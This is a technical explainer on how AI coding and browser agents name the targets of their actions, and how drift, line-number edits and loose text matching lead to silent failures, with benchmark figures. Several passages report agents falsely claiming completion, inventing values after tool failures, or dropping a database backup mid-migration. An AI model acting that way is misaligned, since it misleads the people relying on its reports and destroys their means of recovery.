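# How an AI agent's action interface shapes its errors and their safety

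## What an action interface is and how an action can miss its target

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking steps in an environment such as a code repository, a web browser, a company's booking system or a robot's workbench. The model acts on that environment only through its output, which is usually text. The software around the model, called the harness, reads a command in that output and carries it out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. It also distinguishes proposed actions from executed ones, because the harness has to validate and dispatch each proposed action and may reject it.

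The action interface is the set of commands the model may emit and the rules software follows to carry them out. Most commands specify a target and a change to make there, such as a line of a file and its new text. An agent can specify the right change but the wrong target. The way the interface lets the agent identify targets affects how often this happens and whether anyone notices.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues introduced the term "agent-computer interface" in *SWE-agent* (2024). They treated language models as a new kind of user and got an unchanged model to solve more programming tasks by redesigning its commands. The term covers both the commands and what the software shows the model in return. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls such interfaces transitional and proposes redesigning programs so that machines can call them directly. A direct call must still specify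 a record or file, so an agent could still choose the wrong one.

An agent works in a loop of observing, choosing an action, and acting. When the environment is in state s, the agent receives an observation o = O(s), a partial picture such as a screenshot or a hundred lines of a file. The model chooses an action a based on o and its goal. The harness then applies a to the environment, which moves to a new state. The action interface is at this last step, between the model's output and its effect. By then the environment may no longer be in state s, but the harness applies a to whatever state it is in.

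### Three ways to name a target

Take an everyday edit. A program downloads and uploads files, and its owner asks an agent to raise the download timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Part of the file `client.py` reads as follows, with line numbers on the left:

```
 8  def fetch(url):
 9      retries = 3
10      timeout = 30
11      return get(url, retries, timeout)
12
13  def upload(url, data):
14      timeout = 30
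15      return put(url, data, timeout)
```

| Kind of reference | The edit written that way |
|---|---|
| Positional reference | Replace line 10 with `timeout = 60` |
| Content anchor | Find `retries = 3` followed by `timeout = 30`; replace the pair with `retries = 3` and `timeout = 60` |
| Structured reference | In the function `client.py::fetch`, set `timeout` to 60 |

A positional reference names a target by where it is. It is short and works in any text file. In SWE-agent, for example, the command `edit 404:407` replaced lines 404 to 407 with the text that followed. Screen coordinates and points in space sent to a robot arm are also positional. If an agent refers to a timeout setting as line 10, the number contains no information about timeouts, so the software can't use it to check whether that line holds the setting.

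A content anchor quotes part of the existing content, and the software looks for that quotation before it acts. Because the line `timeout = 30` occurs twice in this file, the command in the table also quotes the line above it. Interfaces have different rules for quotations that match more than once. W3C's *Selectors and States*, a web-standards note on pointing at parts of documents, says software should treat such a quotation as selecting every match. That does little harm when the software is attaching a comment. In an editor, it would also change the upload timeout, so it is better for an editor to stop and require a longer quotation.

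A structured reference uses an identifier from a structure that software maintains, such as the tree of elements behind a web page or the syntax tree of functions, classes and statements that a parser builds from program text. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents commands that address a method as `file.py::ClassName::method`, wherever it is in the file. This kind of reference still works when lines move, but it depends on names. If a file has two functions called `fetch`, the bare name may resolve to the wrong one.

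The W3C note has separate selectors for quotations, character positions and paths through a page's structure. It calls the positional kind "very brittle" when the document changes. Working interfaces often mix these kinds of selector. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, which documents an editing tool for Claude models, lists one command that replaces quoted text and another that inserts text at a line number.

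### Drift and the binding condition

Suppose a colleague deletes four unused lines near the top of `client.py` while the model is writing the edit. Everything below moves up four lines, and line 10 is now the timeout in `upload`. The command to replace line 10 still succeeds, but it sets the upload timeout to 60 and leaves the download timeout at 30. The program runs without errors.

Write Bind(a, s) for the target binding of an action a in a state s, meaning the concrete thing the command refers to in that state. Let s₀ be the state the agent observed and s₁ the state in which the harness executes the command. Drift misdirects the action when

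Bind(a, s₀) ≠ Bind(a, s₁).

The condition comes from *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of browser agents, but it applies equally to files. In the example, Bind(a, s₀) is the timeout in `fetch` and Bind(a, s₁) is the timeout in `upload`.

Drift is any change in the world between the agent's observation and its action taking effect. It often leaves the binding unchanged, as when a colleague edits the bottom of the file and line 10 stays the same. Sometimes drift leaves the reference with no target. If the colleague had renamed `fetch`, the structured command would match no function, and the harness could refuse it without touching the file. Line numbers rarely fail in this helpful way, because every file of ordinary length has a line 10.

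Operating systems have an older version of the problem. A program checks the permissions on a file path and then opens that path, but an attacker can redirect the path to a different file between the two steps. One remedy, described by Jiang and colleagues, is to get a handle to the file object early and use it for all later operations, because the file a path points to can change.

The screen can change between an agent's observation and its action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a mean gap of 6.51 seconds between the two. That figure comes from only ten desktop tasks, but even a second or two is enough for a late-loading advertisement to push a button down the page. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the model saw but became invalid because of a screen change the agent didn't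 cause. This definition is slightly broader than a change of binding, since it also covers cases where the button stays the same but a dialog box covers it.

Drift also affects agents that call tools and never look at a screen. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test environment whose conditions change partway through a task, acting on an outdated state was a dominant failure. Models kept calling the same tools with similar arguments instead of checking the environment first. This failure comes partly from the model, and a better way of naming targets would not by itself have made it recheck the environment.

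### Wrong references and wrong changes

An action can miss its target without drift if its reference was wrong from the start. Let T be the target the agent meant. If the model misreads the listing and writes line 14 when it means line 10, then Bind(a, s₀) and Bind(a, s₁) are the same, but both differ from T. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a web agent that, after a slow page load, believed it was on the profile page of "Mark Johnson" while the screen still showed that of "mike_chen", and applied its actions there. Comparing the page at the two moments might not have revealed the error. If the command had been required to quote the name on the profile, it would probably have failed instead of acting on the wrong one.

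An action can also reach T and do the wrong thing to it. An agent that sets the download timeout to 600, or to 60 when the library counts in milliseconds, has named its target correctly in both states. No choice of reference prevents this kind of error, and neither do pre-action checks on the target, which software runs just before an action takes effect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) proposes checks that establish whether a command can take effect validly and unambiguously as written, and it leaves tests and reviewers to judge whether the change is a good one.

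Telling drift from a bad choice usually takes an experiment, because a missed click looks the same either way. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran agents on five small screen tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task freezes while the model thinks. In Replay, the agent receives changing observations, but a correct response stays correct until the agent acts. In Live, the task itself also keeps changing. One agent succeeded in 96% of Replay runs and 29% of Live runs, so most of its choices were sound, but in Live many were out of date by the time it acted.

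In Chen and Wang's moving-balloon task, a click aimed correctly for the frame the model had seen missed by 84 pixels because the balloon had moved. Re-aiming the pending click at the balloon's newest observed position raised success from 0% to 100%, with no change in response time. Chen and Wang chose tasks that change, so these figures isolate a cause of missed clicks but are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary office work.

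### Success, clean failure and silent failure

An attempted action can end in three ways. In a success, the action has the intended effect. In a clean failure, the harness rejects the action or the action does not apply, and the agent gets a signal it can respond to. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and raises no error. Althoubi sorts outcomes this way in a benchmark of shell commands and code edits.

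Kim and colleagues' syntax-tree tool fails cleanly when it returns "Selector not found" because the named function does not exist, or "Invalid syntax" because the edited file would no longer parse. The misplaced timeout is a silent failure because `timeout = 60` is valid code in either function, so a syntax check would have passed it.

A success rate does not distinguish between the two failures. Suppose two interfaces each handle 100 edits. With the first, 90 succeed and 10 are silently applied in the wrong place. With the second, 75 succeed and the harness rejects 25. The first has the higher success rate, but it leaves 10 errors in the files, where later steps may build on them. The second leaves none, and the agent can reread the file and try again after each rejection.

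The measure that captures this is the rate of silent failure among admitted actions, meaning those the harness let through:

silent failures ÷ (successes + silent failures).

It comes to 10% for the first interface and 0% for the second. The denominator excludes refused actions because counting them would make a bad interface look better. If a harness refuses 90 of 100 edits, applies 5 correctly and misplaces 5, only 5% of attempts fail silently, but half of the applied edits are wrong.

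Small silent failure rates add up over a long task. If each admitted action fails silently with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that n such actions contain no silent failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 50, that is about 36% at q = 2% and about 95% at q = 0.1%. Real errors are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The silent failure rate should be reported alongside how many actions are admitted and succeed, because a harness could avoid all silent failures by refusing every action.

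In practice, one of the two rates can change substantially while the other barely does. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had models design mechanical parts by writing code, and counted a silent failure when the agent declared a valid-looking part finished although it missed the specification. Working in a single pass, DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded in 36% of attempts and failed silently in 18%. When the same model also acted as planner and checker, it succeeded in 38% and failed silently in none. The success rate alone would have made the two arrangements look almost equal. These figures count finished parts over all attempts, not single commands among those admitted.

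The case for preferring clean failures also depends on agents responding to error signals, which they mostly do. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so they actually detected fewer of the wrong values than 58.8% suggests. A misplaced edit followed by a bare success message gives an agent even less to notice than a wrong value does.

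*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that how often agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, after a tool failed depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Unnoticed errors can then lead to false reports about the whole task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly state when they are done, it attributes 75.8% of failures to claims of completion that the system's own data contradicted.

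### Recoverability and auditability

Recoverability is how readily someone can notice a wrong action and reverse its effects. The action must be noticed before it can be reversed, and Althoubi points out that a system that rolls back on error never rolls back a silent failure, because no error occurs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats reversibility as dependent on what the acting party can restore or compensate for with the recovery mechanisms it has, and warns that replacing a file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work. Restoring this morning's `client.py` would repair the upload timeout but also bring back the four lines the colleague deleted. An agent can also destroy the means of recovery. In a database migration described in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent dropped the backup before the transfer was complete.

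Auditability is how well a reviewer can establish from the record what an action was aimed at and what it changed. It is separate from the ability to reverse an effect, though the two are easily confused because *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists "action recoverability" as one dimension of auditability. A system can be able to reverse effects with hardly any auditability. Suppose an agent spends a day clicking through the settings of an office computer. The harness takes a snapshot of the whole machine each morning, and its log holds entries such as "click at (640, 312)", with no screenshots. If someone notices a wrong setting, restoring the snapshot undoes the day's work, but a reviewer can't tell from the log which click changed the setting or which control the agent meant to press. Conversely, the record of an email to the wrong customer may be complete even though sending it can't be undone.

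Whether such a record exists depends on the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the harness as the place where audit evidence is produced or lost, and cites a replay of existing agent logs that rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Without timestamps or another way to link what the agent observed to the state in which its action ran, a reviewer who finds that the agent changed the wrong timeout cannot easily tell whether the agent chose the wrong line or the file changed after the agent read it.

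## Editing files by line number and by quoted text

Most coding agents change files with one of three kinds of command. A line-range replacement gives two line numbers and the new text. A search-and-replace edit quotes the old text and supplies the new. A unified diff gives line numbers and also quotes the lines around the change. All three can express the same edit, but they differ in what the software can check before it writes to the file.

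### Replacing a range of lines

To replace a range of lines, the software opens the current version of the file, deletes the lines from the first number to the second, and inserts the new text in their place. It can reject a range that runs past the end of the file, but the command, like any positional reference, includes no old text to compare with the lines being deleted.

Suppose an agent is simplifying a web application and reads this part of `reports.py`:

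```
39  @require_login
40  def delete_report(report_id):
41      report = find(report_id)
        (ten more lines)
52      return True
```

Line 39 makes the application turn away visitors who haven't signed in. The agent wants a shorter version of the function below it, so it sends the command "replace lines 40 to 52" with four new lines. Before the command runs, a colleague adds an import at the top of the file. Everything below moves down by one, so the function now occupies lines 41 to 53 and line 40 is `@require_login`. The command deletes the login check and all of the old function except its last line. The file now reads:

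```
40  def delete_report(report_id):
41      report = find(report_id)
42      report.delete()
43      return True
44      return True
```

Anyone can now delete reports without signing in, but the agent has received a success message. The code is valid Python, the second `return True` never runs, and a test that deletes a report as a signed-in user still passes.

An agent's own edits also shift line numbers. If the command above had worked as intended, it would have made the file nine lines shorter, and every line number the agent remembered from below the edit would have been nine too high. To avoid this, the agent can reread the file after each edit or work from the bottom up, or the harness can interpret every number against the original version. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes a format that takes the last approach. The model writes the edited file as a list of line ranges to copy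 from the original, with new text between them. This avoids renumbering within one edit, but a colleague's change would still shift the lines.

### Quoting the text to replace

In a search-and-replace edit, the agent sends the thirteen old lines of the function and the four new ones. The software searches the current file for the old text and counts the matches. If there is exactly one, it replaces the old text with the new. If there are none, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. If there are several, it may reject the edit, replace only the first match or replace them all, depending on how it is designed.

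The colleague's import does no harm here because the software finds the quoted lines at 41 to 53 and replaces them, leaving the login check in place. If the colleague had instead added a line inside the function, the quotation would match nothing, and the failed match would be a sign that the agent should read the file again.

The editor checks only the text the agent quotes, so the edit would still have applied if the colleague had deleted `@require_login`. The quoted text can also have a unique match in the wrong place. In the earlier `client.py` example, the line `timeout = 30` appeared in both `fetch` and `upload`. Suppose the agent quotes only that line, intending to edit `fetch`, just after a colleague has changed the timeout there to 45. The quoted line now occurs only in `upload`, so even an editor that requires a unique match will change the wrong setting. If the agent had also quoted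 the `retries = 3` line, the edit would have failed.

Exact matching also rejects edits over trivial differences, such as a tab where the model wrote four spaces, so many editors loosen the rule. Whitespace-normalised matching ignores differences in spacing. Fuzzy matching scores each stretch of the file by its similarity to the quotation and accepts the best one if its score passes a threshold. It can find the right passage when the model copied it slightly wrong or the text has since changed a little, but it can also match a different passage that looks similar. This is a real danger in code, where neighbouring functions often differ by a word or two.

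### The unified diff

A unified diff divides a change into blocks called hunks. The timeout edit from `client.py` would look like this, with less context than usual:

```
@@ -8,4 +8,4 @@
 def fetch(url):
     retries = 3
-    timeout = 30
+    timeout = 60
     return get(url, retries, timeout)
```

The header means that the hunk covers four lines starting at line 8 in both the old file and the new one. A minus sign marks a line to delete, a plus sign marks a line to add, and a leading space marks a context line, which stays the same. Diffs normally include three context lines on each side of a change.

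GNU patch, the standard program for applying diffs, first looks for the old lines at the place the header gives. If they aren't there, it searches further up and down the file. If that fails, it can try again ignoring the outermost context lines, up to a limit called the fuzz factor. When nothing fits, it rejects the hunk. If a colleague had deleted four lines near the top of `client.py`, GNU patch would find the hunk at line 4 and change the right timeout. When the same lines occur twice, it uses the line number in the header to help choose between them.

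This protection comes from the program that applies the diff, and not all programs provide it. The patching tool in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) skips the comparison and uses only the line numbers, so a unified diff works like a line-range replacement. The tool in *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) ignores the line numbers wherever the quoted lines are enough to find the place, so the diff works more like search-and-replace. Results for "unified diffs" are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each study applied them.

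### What models get wrong when they write edits

Language models are poor at counting lines. Cheng and colleagues measured how much this matters by training the same small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write edits in several formats and running the edited programs against tests. Some versions of the model saw plain code, and others saw code with a number printed beside each line. The figures are average pass rates over five sets of editing tasks.

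| Format the model wrote | Plain code | Numbered code |
|---|---|---|
| Line-numbered diff, no context lines | 14.1% | 31.1% |
| Line-numbered diff, three context lines | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| Quoted text, as short as uniqueness allows | 45.7% | – |
| Quoted text with at least three context lines | 54.4% | – |
| Whole program rewritten | 57.1% | – |

Printing the line numbers more than doubled the pass rate of the barest format, so many of its failures came from the model having to count lines. Both numbered formats still did worse than quoted text. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, passed 48.5% of tests with numbered code and context lines, compared with 63.9% when it rewrote the whole program.

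The line numbers explain only part of the gap between 37.7% and 54.4%. Cheng and colleagues wrote their quoted edits as one old block followed by one new block, whereas a unified diff mixes kept, deleted and added lines. When the model wrote quoted edits in the mixed style, without line numbers, its pass rate was 45.1%. By that comparison, a little under half of the gap comes from the line numbers and the rest from the mixing.

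The two ways of locating an edit also failed differently. Patches that used line numbers nearly always applied, but a linter, a program that scans code for mistakes, then found extensive damage in the results. Edits that used quoted text often failed to apply because the model had quoted too little for the match to be unique. The damage from numbered patches was partly due to the patching tool, which had no way to reject a wrong line number that looked plausible. Still, the model made these errors itself, on files that nobody else was changing, and with line numbers the errors were written into the code.

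The last line of a range seems harder to get right than the first. Liu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose which lines of a file to copy. It chose the correct first line for about 65% of ranges and the correct last line for 45 to 51%. In a separate test without a model, Liu moved the endpoints of correct ranges at random by up to one line, and the share of 482 documents that came out exactly right fell from 100% to 15.5%. Most of that fall is arithmetic, since a range in the middle of a document stays correct only if neither endpoint moves, which has a one in nine chance. Still, the test shows that the format tolerates little error, because a line number that is off by one identifies a different line, while a quotation with a misspelt word may still identify the right passage.

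Off-by-one errors also turn up in a production system. Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, describe a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. It reads numbered code and writes patches that each give a file, a line number, at least one line to delete, and any lines to add. Even a pure insertion has to delete a line and put it back. To add a setting below the download timeout, the model would write:

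```
client.py:10
-    timeout = 30
+    timeout = 30
+    verify = True
```

The teams report that requiring this anchoring deletion reduced off-by-one errors in the line numbers in preliminary experiments, but they don't say by how much. Some errors remained. Earlier versions of the model sometimes wrote the right content for a series of insertions but placed each one a line or a few lines off, for example putting a `password` field before `email` when the programmer had been adding it after. The teams had a language model rewrite such examples in the training data. They also count a patch as critically invalid if its first deleted line doesn't match the line it names, or if the added lines repeat the code just above or below, which is a common sign of a misplaced edit.

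*Diff-XYZ* tests how well models write an edit format separately from how well they decide what to change. Glukhov and colleagues gave models the code before and after 1,000 real edits in five programming languages, and asked for a diff that would turn the old code into the new. They applied each diff and checked whether it produced the new code exactly, apart from blank lines.

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
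|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |

Search-and-replace worked best for every model here except GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this is because the model doesn't have to keep a whole diff consistent, with correct header counts and the right number of context lines, and because an error in one replacement doesn't spoil the others. Removing the line numbers from unified diffs lowered GPT-4.1's score from 81% to 69% but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 72% to 76%. The patching tool hardly used those numbers, so they may have helped some models write their hunks in order, or models may do better with diffs that look like the ones in their training data.

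A model's familiarity with an edit format matters. When the prompt didn't describe the unified format, GPT-4.1 gave more than half of its answers in V4A, a patch format that OpenAI had trained it to write, and only 36% of its diffs applied successfully. With a description, 79% did. Familiarity may also explain why not all the evidence favours search-and-replace. Glukhov and colleagues note that the makers of the coding agent Aider reported in 2024 that switching from search-and-replace to unified diffs improved their results.

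An answer in the wrong format usually fails without changing the file, because the software can't parse it. A diff that applies but produces the wrong file is worse. In the run with a format description, 58% of GPT-4o's unified diffs applied but only 38% produced exactly the intended code, so about a third of the diffs that applied gave a different result. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 89% and 85%, so about one in twenty of the diffs that applied gave a different result. Most of these files were close to the intended ones, and the figures don't distinguish a correct change in the wrong place from a wrong change in the right place. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and answered in a single pass without extended reasoning, so current models probably make fewer such errors.

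Locating an edit by quoted text can fail even when the model quotes the text correctly. Liu used a program to derive search-and-replace edits and unified diffs from 97 pairs of original and corrected documents, so every edit was correct, and applied them with an applier in the style of Aider's. Eleven of the 97 search-and-replace edits produced the wrong document, all because the quoted text occurred more than once and the applier changed the first occurrence. Six of the eleven were among 31 edits to prose, two among 33 to Python and three among 33 to JavaScript. The unified diffs all produced the right document, but they averaged 68 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), compared with 48 for search-and-replace and 274 for rewriting the document.

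If the applier had refused ambiguous quotations, all eleven cases would have been clean failures. The figure of 11 in 97 therefore depends on both short quotations and a rule that applies each edit at the first match. It is also based on unified diffs whose line numbers were always correct, which models don't reliably supply.

### Applying edits to files that have changed

Althoubi tested the step after the model finishes, when software applies the edit to a file that has since changed. The benchmark has 640 edits to 224 real Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first decided what the resulting file should look like, then wrote the edit in each format, and then disturbed only the part that locates the edit. These disturbances imitate drift by inserting or deleting lines above the target, or by changing indentation but not words. Each of the 23,040 trials could then be checked against the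 known correct file.

Without a disturbance, every format in the table below applied every edit correctly. With one, they separated sharply.

| Format and matching rule | Correct | Refused | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line range | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Quoted text, exact | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Quoted text, whitespace-normalised | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Quoted text, fuzzy | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
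| Unified diff, applied by GNU patch | 37.5–53.6% | 46.4–62.5% | 0% |

When lines shifted by one, edits by line range corrupted 99.1% of files without an error. The two stricter kinds of quotation never corrupted a file silently, though exact matching refused most of the disturbed edits. Edits that named a function to replace went wrong in 12.7% of cases even without drift, because of duplicate names.

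Fuzzy matching looks like the best compromise for single-hunk edits, but its silent failure rate rose from 2.3% to 39% when edits had more than one hunk. Splitting a change into hunks leaves less quoted text in each, and a shorter quotation resembles more places in a file. The fuzzy matcher never rejected any of these edits, so it applied every failed one in the wrong place. Exact and whitespace-normalised matching still had no silent failures, and neither did unified diffs, in which each hunk includes its own context.

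The 99.1% rate is close to what the format implies, because Althoubi imposed the shift and a line range contains nothing that could reveal it. The experiment confirms that the software behaves as its design suggests, but it did not measure how often files shift between an agent's reading and its edit. If the file has shifted before one line-range edit in fifty, about 2% of those edits will change the wrong lines. If the agent rereads the file before each edit and nobody else is working on it, the rate could be close to zero. The model's own miscounting would add to either figure, since the benchmark starts from correct edits.

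The formats in the table also don't all face the same disturbances, because each row pools whichever ones apply to that format. Shifting the lines in a file greatly affects edits by line number but not edits by quotation, while changing the indentation does the reverse. The low success rate of exact quotation thus reflects how much re-indentation the benchmark contains. An agent working on files that nobody re-indents would have far fewer edits refused.

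The zero rate of silent failures for quoted text depends on how the software handles repeated matches. When Althoubi let it take the first match it found, silent failures rose to 2.0% for exact matching and 2.3% for whitespace-normalised matching. The same fault spoiled 11 of Liu's 97 edits, a higher rate, probably because many of those edits were to prose and their quotations were short. The disturbances don't change the file's wording, so they don't include the case in which a colleague edits the intended line and an identical line elsewhere becomes the only match. Exact quotation can fail silently there, and a benchmark with such cases would probably report a rate a little above zero.

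Althoubi made all the errors artificially and tested only nine edits from a real model, all of them valid. But the pattern also held on 55 edits to requests, a widely used Python library outside the original set, where line ranges failed silently every time and fuzzy matching did so in 2.5% of cases. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the same pattern for errors that models actually make. Their edits located by line number applied and did damage, while those located by quoted text often failed to apply. Neither study reports how often agents misplace edits when working on shared code.

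### Robust-Apply and its price

Althoubi also designed Robust-Apply, a stricter way to apply edits. It takes a file, a quoted anchor and a replacement, and proceeds as follows.

1. If the anchor is smaller than a minimum size K, refuse the edit. A very short quotation is weak evidence of anything.
2. Look for the anchor exactly, and then with whitespace normalised. If either search finds exactly one match, make the replacement there.
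3. Otherwise, score every candidate passage for similarity and take the best two, with scores s₁ and s₂.
4. Apply the edit at the best passage only if s₁ ≥ τ and s₁ − s₂ ≥ δ. The first condition requires a close match and the second requires a clear winner.
5. In every other case, refuse and report the failure.

In the main experiment K was 2 (presumably lines), τ was 0.90 and δ was 0.20. If the best passage scores 0.95 and the next best scores 0.60, Robust-Apply accepts the edit. If the next best scores 0.85, it refuses, because the gap of 0.10 is below δ and the second passage might be the intended one. An ordinary fuzzy matcher would accept both edits. Robust-Apply also refuses an edit when two passages match perfectly, because both score 1 and the gap is zero.

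Over 8,320 trials, covering every format and disturbance and the multi-hunk edits, Robust-Apply made one silent error. It occurred when GNU patch, running with a nonzero fuzz factor, applied a hunk at a shifted location, so even a unified diff is not perfectly safe when the patching program may ignore some of the context. Lowering the fuzz factor removes the error. The silent error rate doesn't seem sensitive to the exact settings, since it stayed at or below 0.05% when Althoubi varied τ from 0.85 to 0.95 and δ from 0.10 to 0.30. These rates count refused edits in the denominator, so the rate among applied edits must be somewhat higher, though still very small.

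Robust-Apply makes fewer silent errors than ordinary fuzzy matching, but it refuses far more edits. On disturbed edits with a single hunk, fuzzy matching applied 98% correctly and about 2% silently wrong, while Robust-Apply applied 51% correctly and refused nearly all the rest. For each silent error it prevented, Robust-Apply refused more than twenty edits that fuzzy matching would have applied correctly.

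Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each outcome. After a refusal, the agent can quote the current text, so a second attempt should succeed. A silent error may do no harm if a test catches it, or a great deal if it removes a login check. Robust-Apply also lost none of the undisturbed quoted edits, so its refusals affect only disturbed ones. Althoubi recommends ordinary fuzzy matching where tests or reviewers will reliably catch a misplaced edit, and the stricter method where they won't.

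### The matching rules of working agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the July 2026 source code of eleven agent systems. Ten of them edit code, and their rules for matching quoted text range from a single strict test to long series of looser tests.

| Agent | What it accepts as the target | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | An exact quotation that occurs once | Error with some context |
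| OpenHands | An exact quotation that occurs once; two other editing tools as well | Error |
| Mistral Vibe | An exact quotation that occurs once, unless the model asks to replace every match | Error |
| Pi | An exact quotation, or one that matches after normalising characters and spacing | Error asking for a unique quotation |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Hunks in OpenAI's own patch format | Retries by hunk |
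| Aider | An exact match, then a fuzzy one; thirteen formats, chosen by model | Suggests similar lines |
| OpenCode | Nine stages, down to a similarity of 0.65; a patch format for GPT models | Separate errors for "not found" and "ambiguous" |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Nine strategies, some with thresholds of 0.50 to 0.80 | Suggests the closest lines; rewrites the file after three failures |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Exact, flexible spacing, pattern and then fuzzy matching | A second model call repairs the edit |
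| Mini-SWE-Agent | Whatever a shell command such as `sed` matches | The shell's own error, if any |

None of the ten relies mainly on replacing numbered lines. The strict systems refuse more edits but misplace fewer, and some of the looser ones try to limit the risk of misplaced edits. OpenCode rejects a match that is out of proportion to the quoted text. Hermes validates a patch before applying it. Aider has a component that rewrites each line's indentation relative to the line above, so that a block still matches after someone moves it one level deeper. It restores the real indentation when it writes the result. This handles the main disturbance in Althoubi's benchmark and still requires the wording to match exactly.

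When every search has failed, Gemini CLI's last step is to have a second language model rewrite the failed quotation and replacement, using an instruction that describes the edit. This can rescue an edit whose quotation had a small copying error. But if the second model takes its new quotation from the current file, the match is sure to succeed, so it is no longer evidence that the first model identified the right passage. The safety of the edit then depends on whether the second model correctly infers the intended edit.

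At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent has no editing tool, so the model edits files with shell commands. A `sed` substitution changes every line that matches its pattern, whether that is forty lines or none, and neither case produces an error unless the model adds its own check.

Barbaste and colleagues see signs that better models are making tolerant matching less necessary. Their example is Mistral Vibe, which dropped its search-and-replace tool between April and July 2026 in favour of Claude Code's strict rule. As they note, though, the old tool's fuzzy matcher only suggested the closest passage in its error messages and never applied a fuzzy edit, which weakens the example. Hermes and OpenCode, both new to the July study, have the longest chains of tolerant matching in the set. Comments in their source code trace the idea from Gemini CLI and another agent, Cline, to OpenCode, and from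 OpenCode to Hermes. Tolerant matching may therefore have spread as much through copying as through independent tests.

The study describes the rules but doesn't measure how often each one misplaces an edit. The thresholds can't substitute for that measurement, because a similarity of 0.65 by OpenCode's method is a different quantity from 0.90 by Althoubi's. A tool's description is also an unreliable guide to what the tool checks. The description OpenCode gives the model includes a warning that an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read. A model that relies on the warning could take a successful edit as proof that it had read the file.

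## Adding a content check to a line number

Tagging each line with a hash adds a content check to the line number, so the model doesn't have to quote the old text. A hash is a code that a program computes from text. The same text always produces the same code, and different text usually produces a different one.

Can Bölük, in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026), introduced the method for his own coding agent, oh-my-pi. When the model reads a file, the harness shows each line with its number and a hash of two or three characters. The function from the `reports.py` example might look like this:

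```
39:c7|@require_login
40:5e|def delete_report(report_id):
41:b0|    report = find(report_id)
      (ten more lines)
52:1d|    return True
```

To shorten the function, the model sends `replace 40:5e through 52:1d` with the new lines. The harness opens the current file, hashes lines 40 and 52 again, and makes the replacement only if both hashes match. If a colleague has added an import at the top, line 40 is now `@require_login`, and its hash is `c7` instead of `5e`. The harness refuses the edit, so the login check stays in place, and the model can read the file again.

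### The arithmetic of short tags

oh-my-opencode, a coding agent that turned this kind of editing on by default in its version 3.8.0, uses tags of two letters from a 16-letter alphabet. That gives 16 × 16 = 256 tags. If the text on a line has changed, the new text has the same tag by chance once in 256 times, or about 0.4%. For a range, both ends have to match by chance, which happens about once in 65,000 times. If the file has shifted before one edit in fifty, tags would cut the share of misplaced single-line edits from about 2% to about 0.008%.

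The tag can't replace the line number, because different lines can share a tag. A 300-line file has 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs of lines. If one pair in 256 shares a tag, there are about 175 such pairs, and any given line has a 69% chance of sharing its tag with at least one other. The agent therefore still needs the number to locate the line, and the tag only to check that the line still has the expected text.

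These odds apply only to lines with different text. Identical lines, which are common in code, always have identical tags, however long the tags are. In the `client.py` example, the two timeout lines are identical, so the tag would still match after the colleague's deletion and the agent would change the wrong line.

*pi-hashline-edit*, a later version of the tool, deals with this by computing each hash from a line and its two neighbours. The line above the timeout is `retries = 3` in one function and `def upload(url, data):` in the other, so the tags would almost certainly differ. But changing one line also invalidates the tags of the lines above and below it.

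Another weakness of a range is that the harness checks only its two ends. Suppose the colleague rewrites line 45 of `reports.py` so that the function records who deleted the report. Lines 40 and 52 stay the same, so both tags match and the agent's shorter function overwrites the colleague's change. Longer tags wouldn't help, since the harness doesn't check line 45. A search-and-replace edit would have failed here because it quotes all thirteen lines.

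### Whether tags raise task success

Bölük built a benchmark to compare his format with OpenAI's patch format and with search-and-replace. Each task starts with a file from the source code of React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. A program introduces one small bug, such as a swapped operator or a removed early return, and the model gets a plain English description of the bug. The model passes if the file matches the original after automatic formatting. Bölük tested sixteen models on 180 tasks, with three runs of each task.

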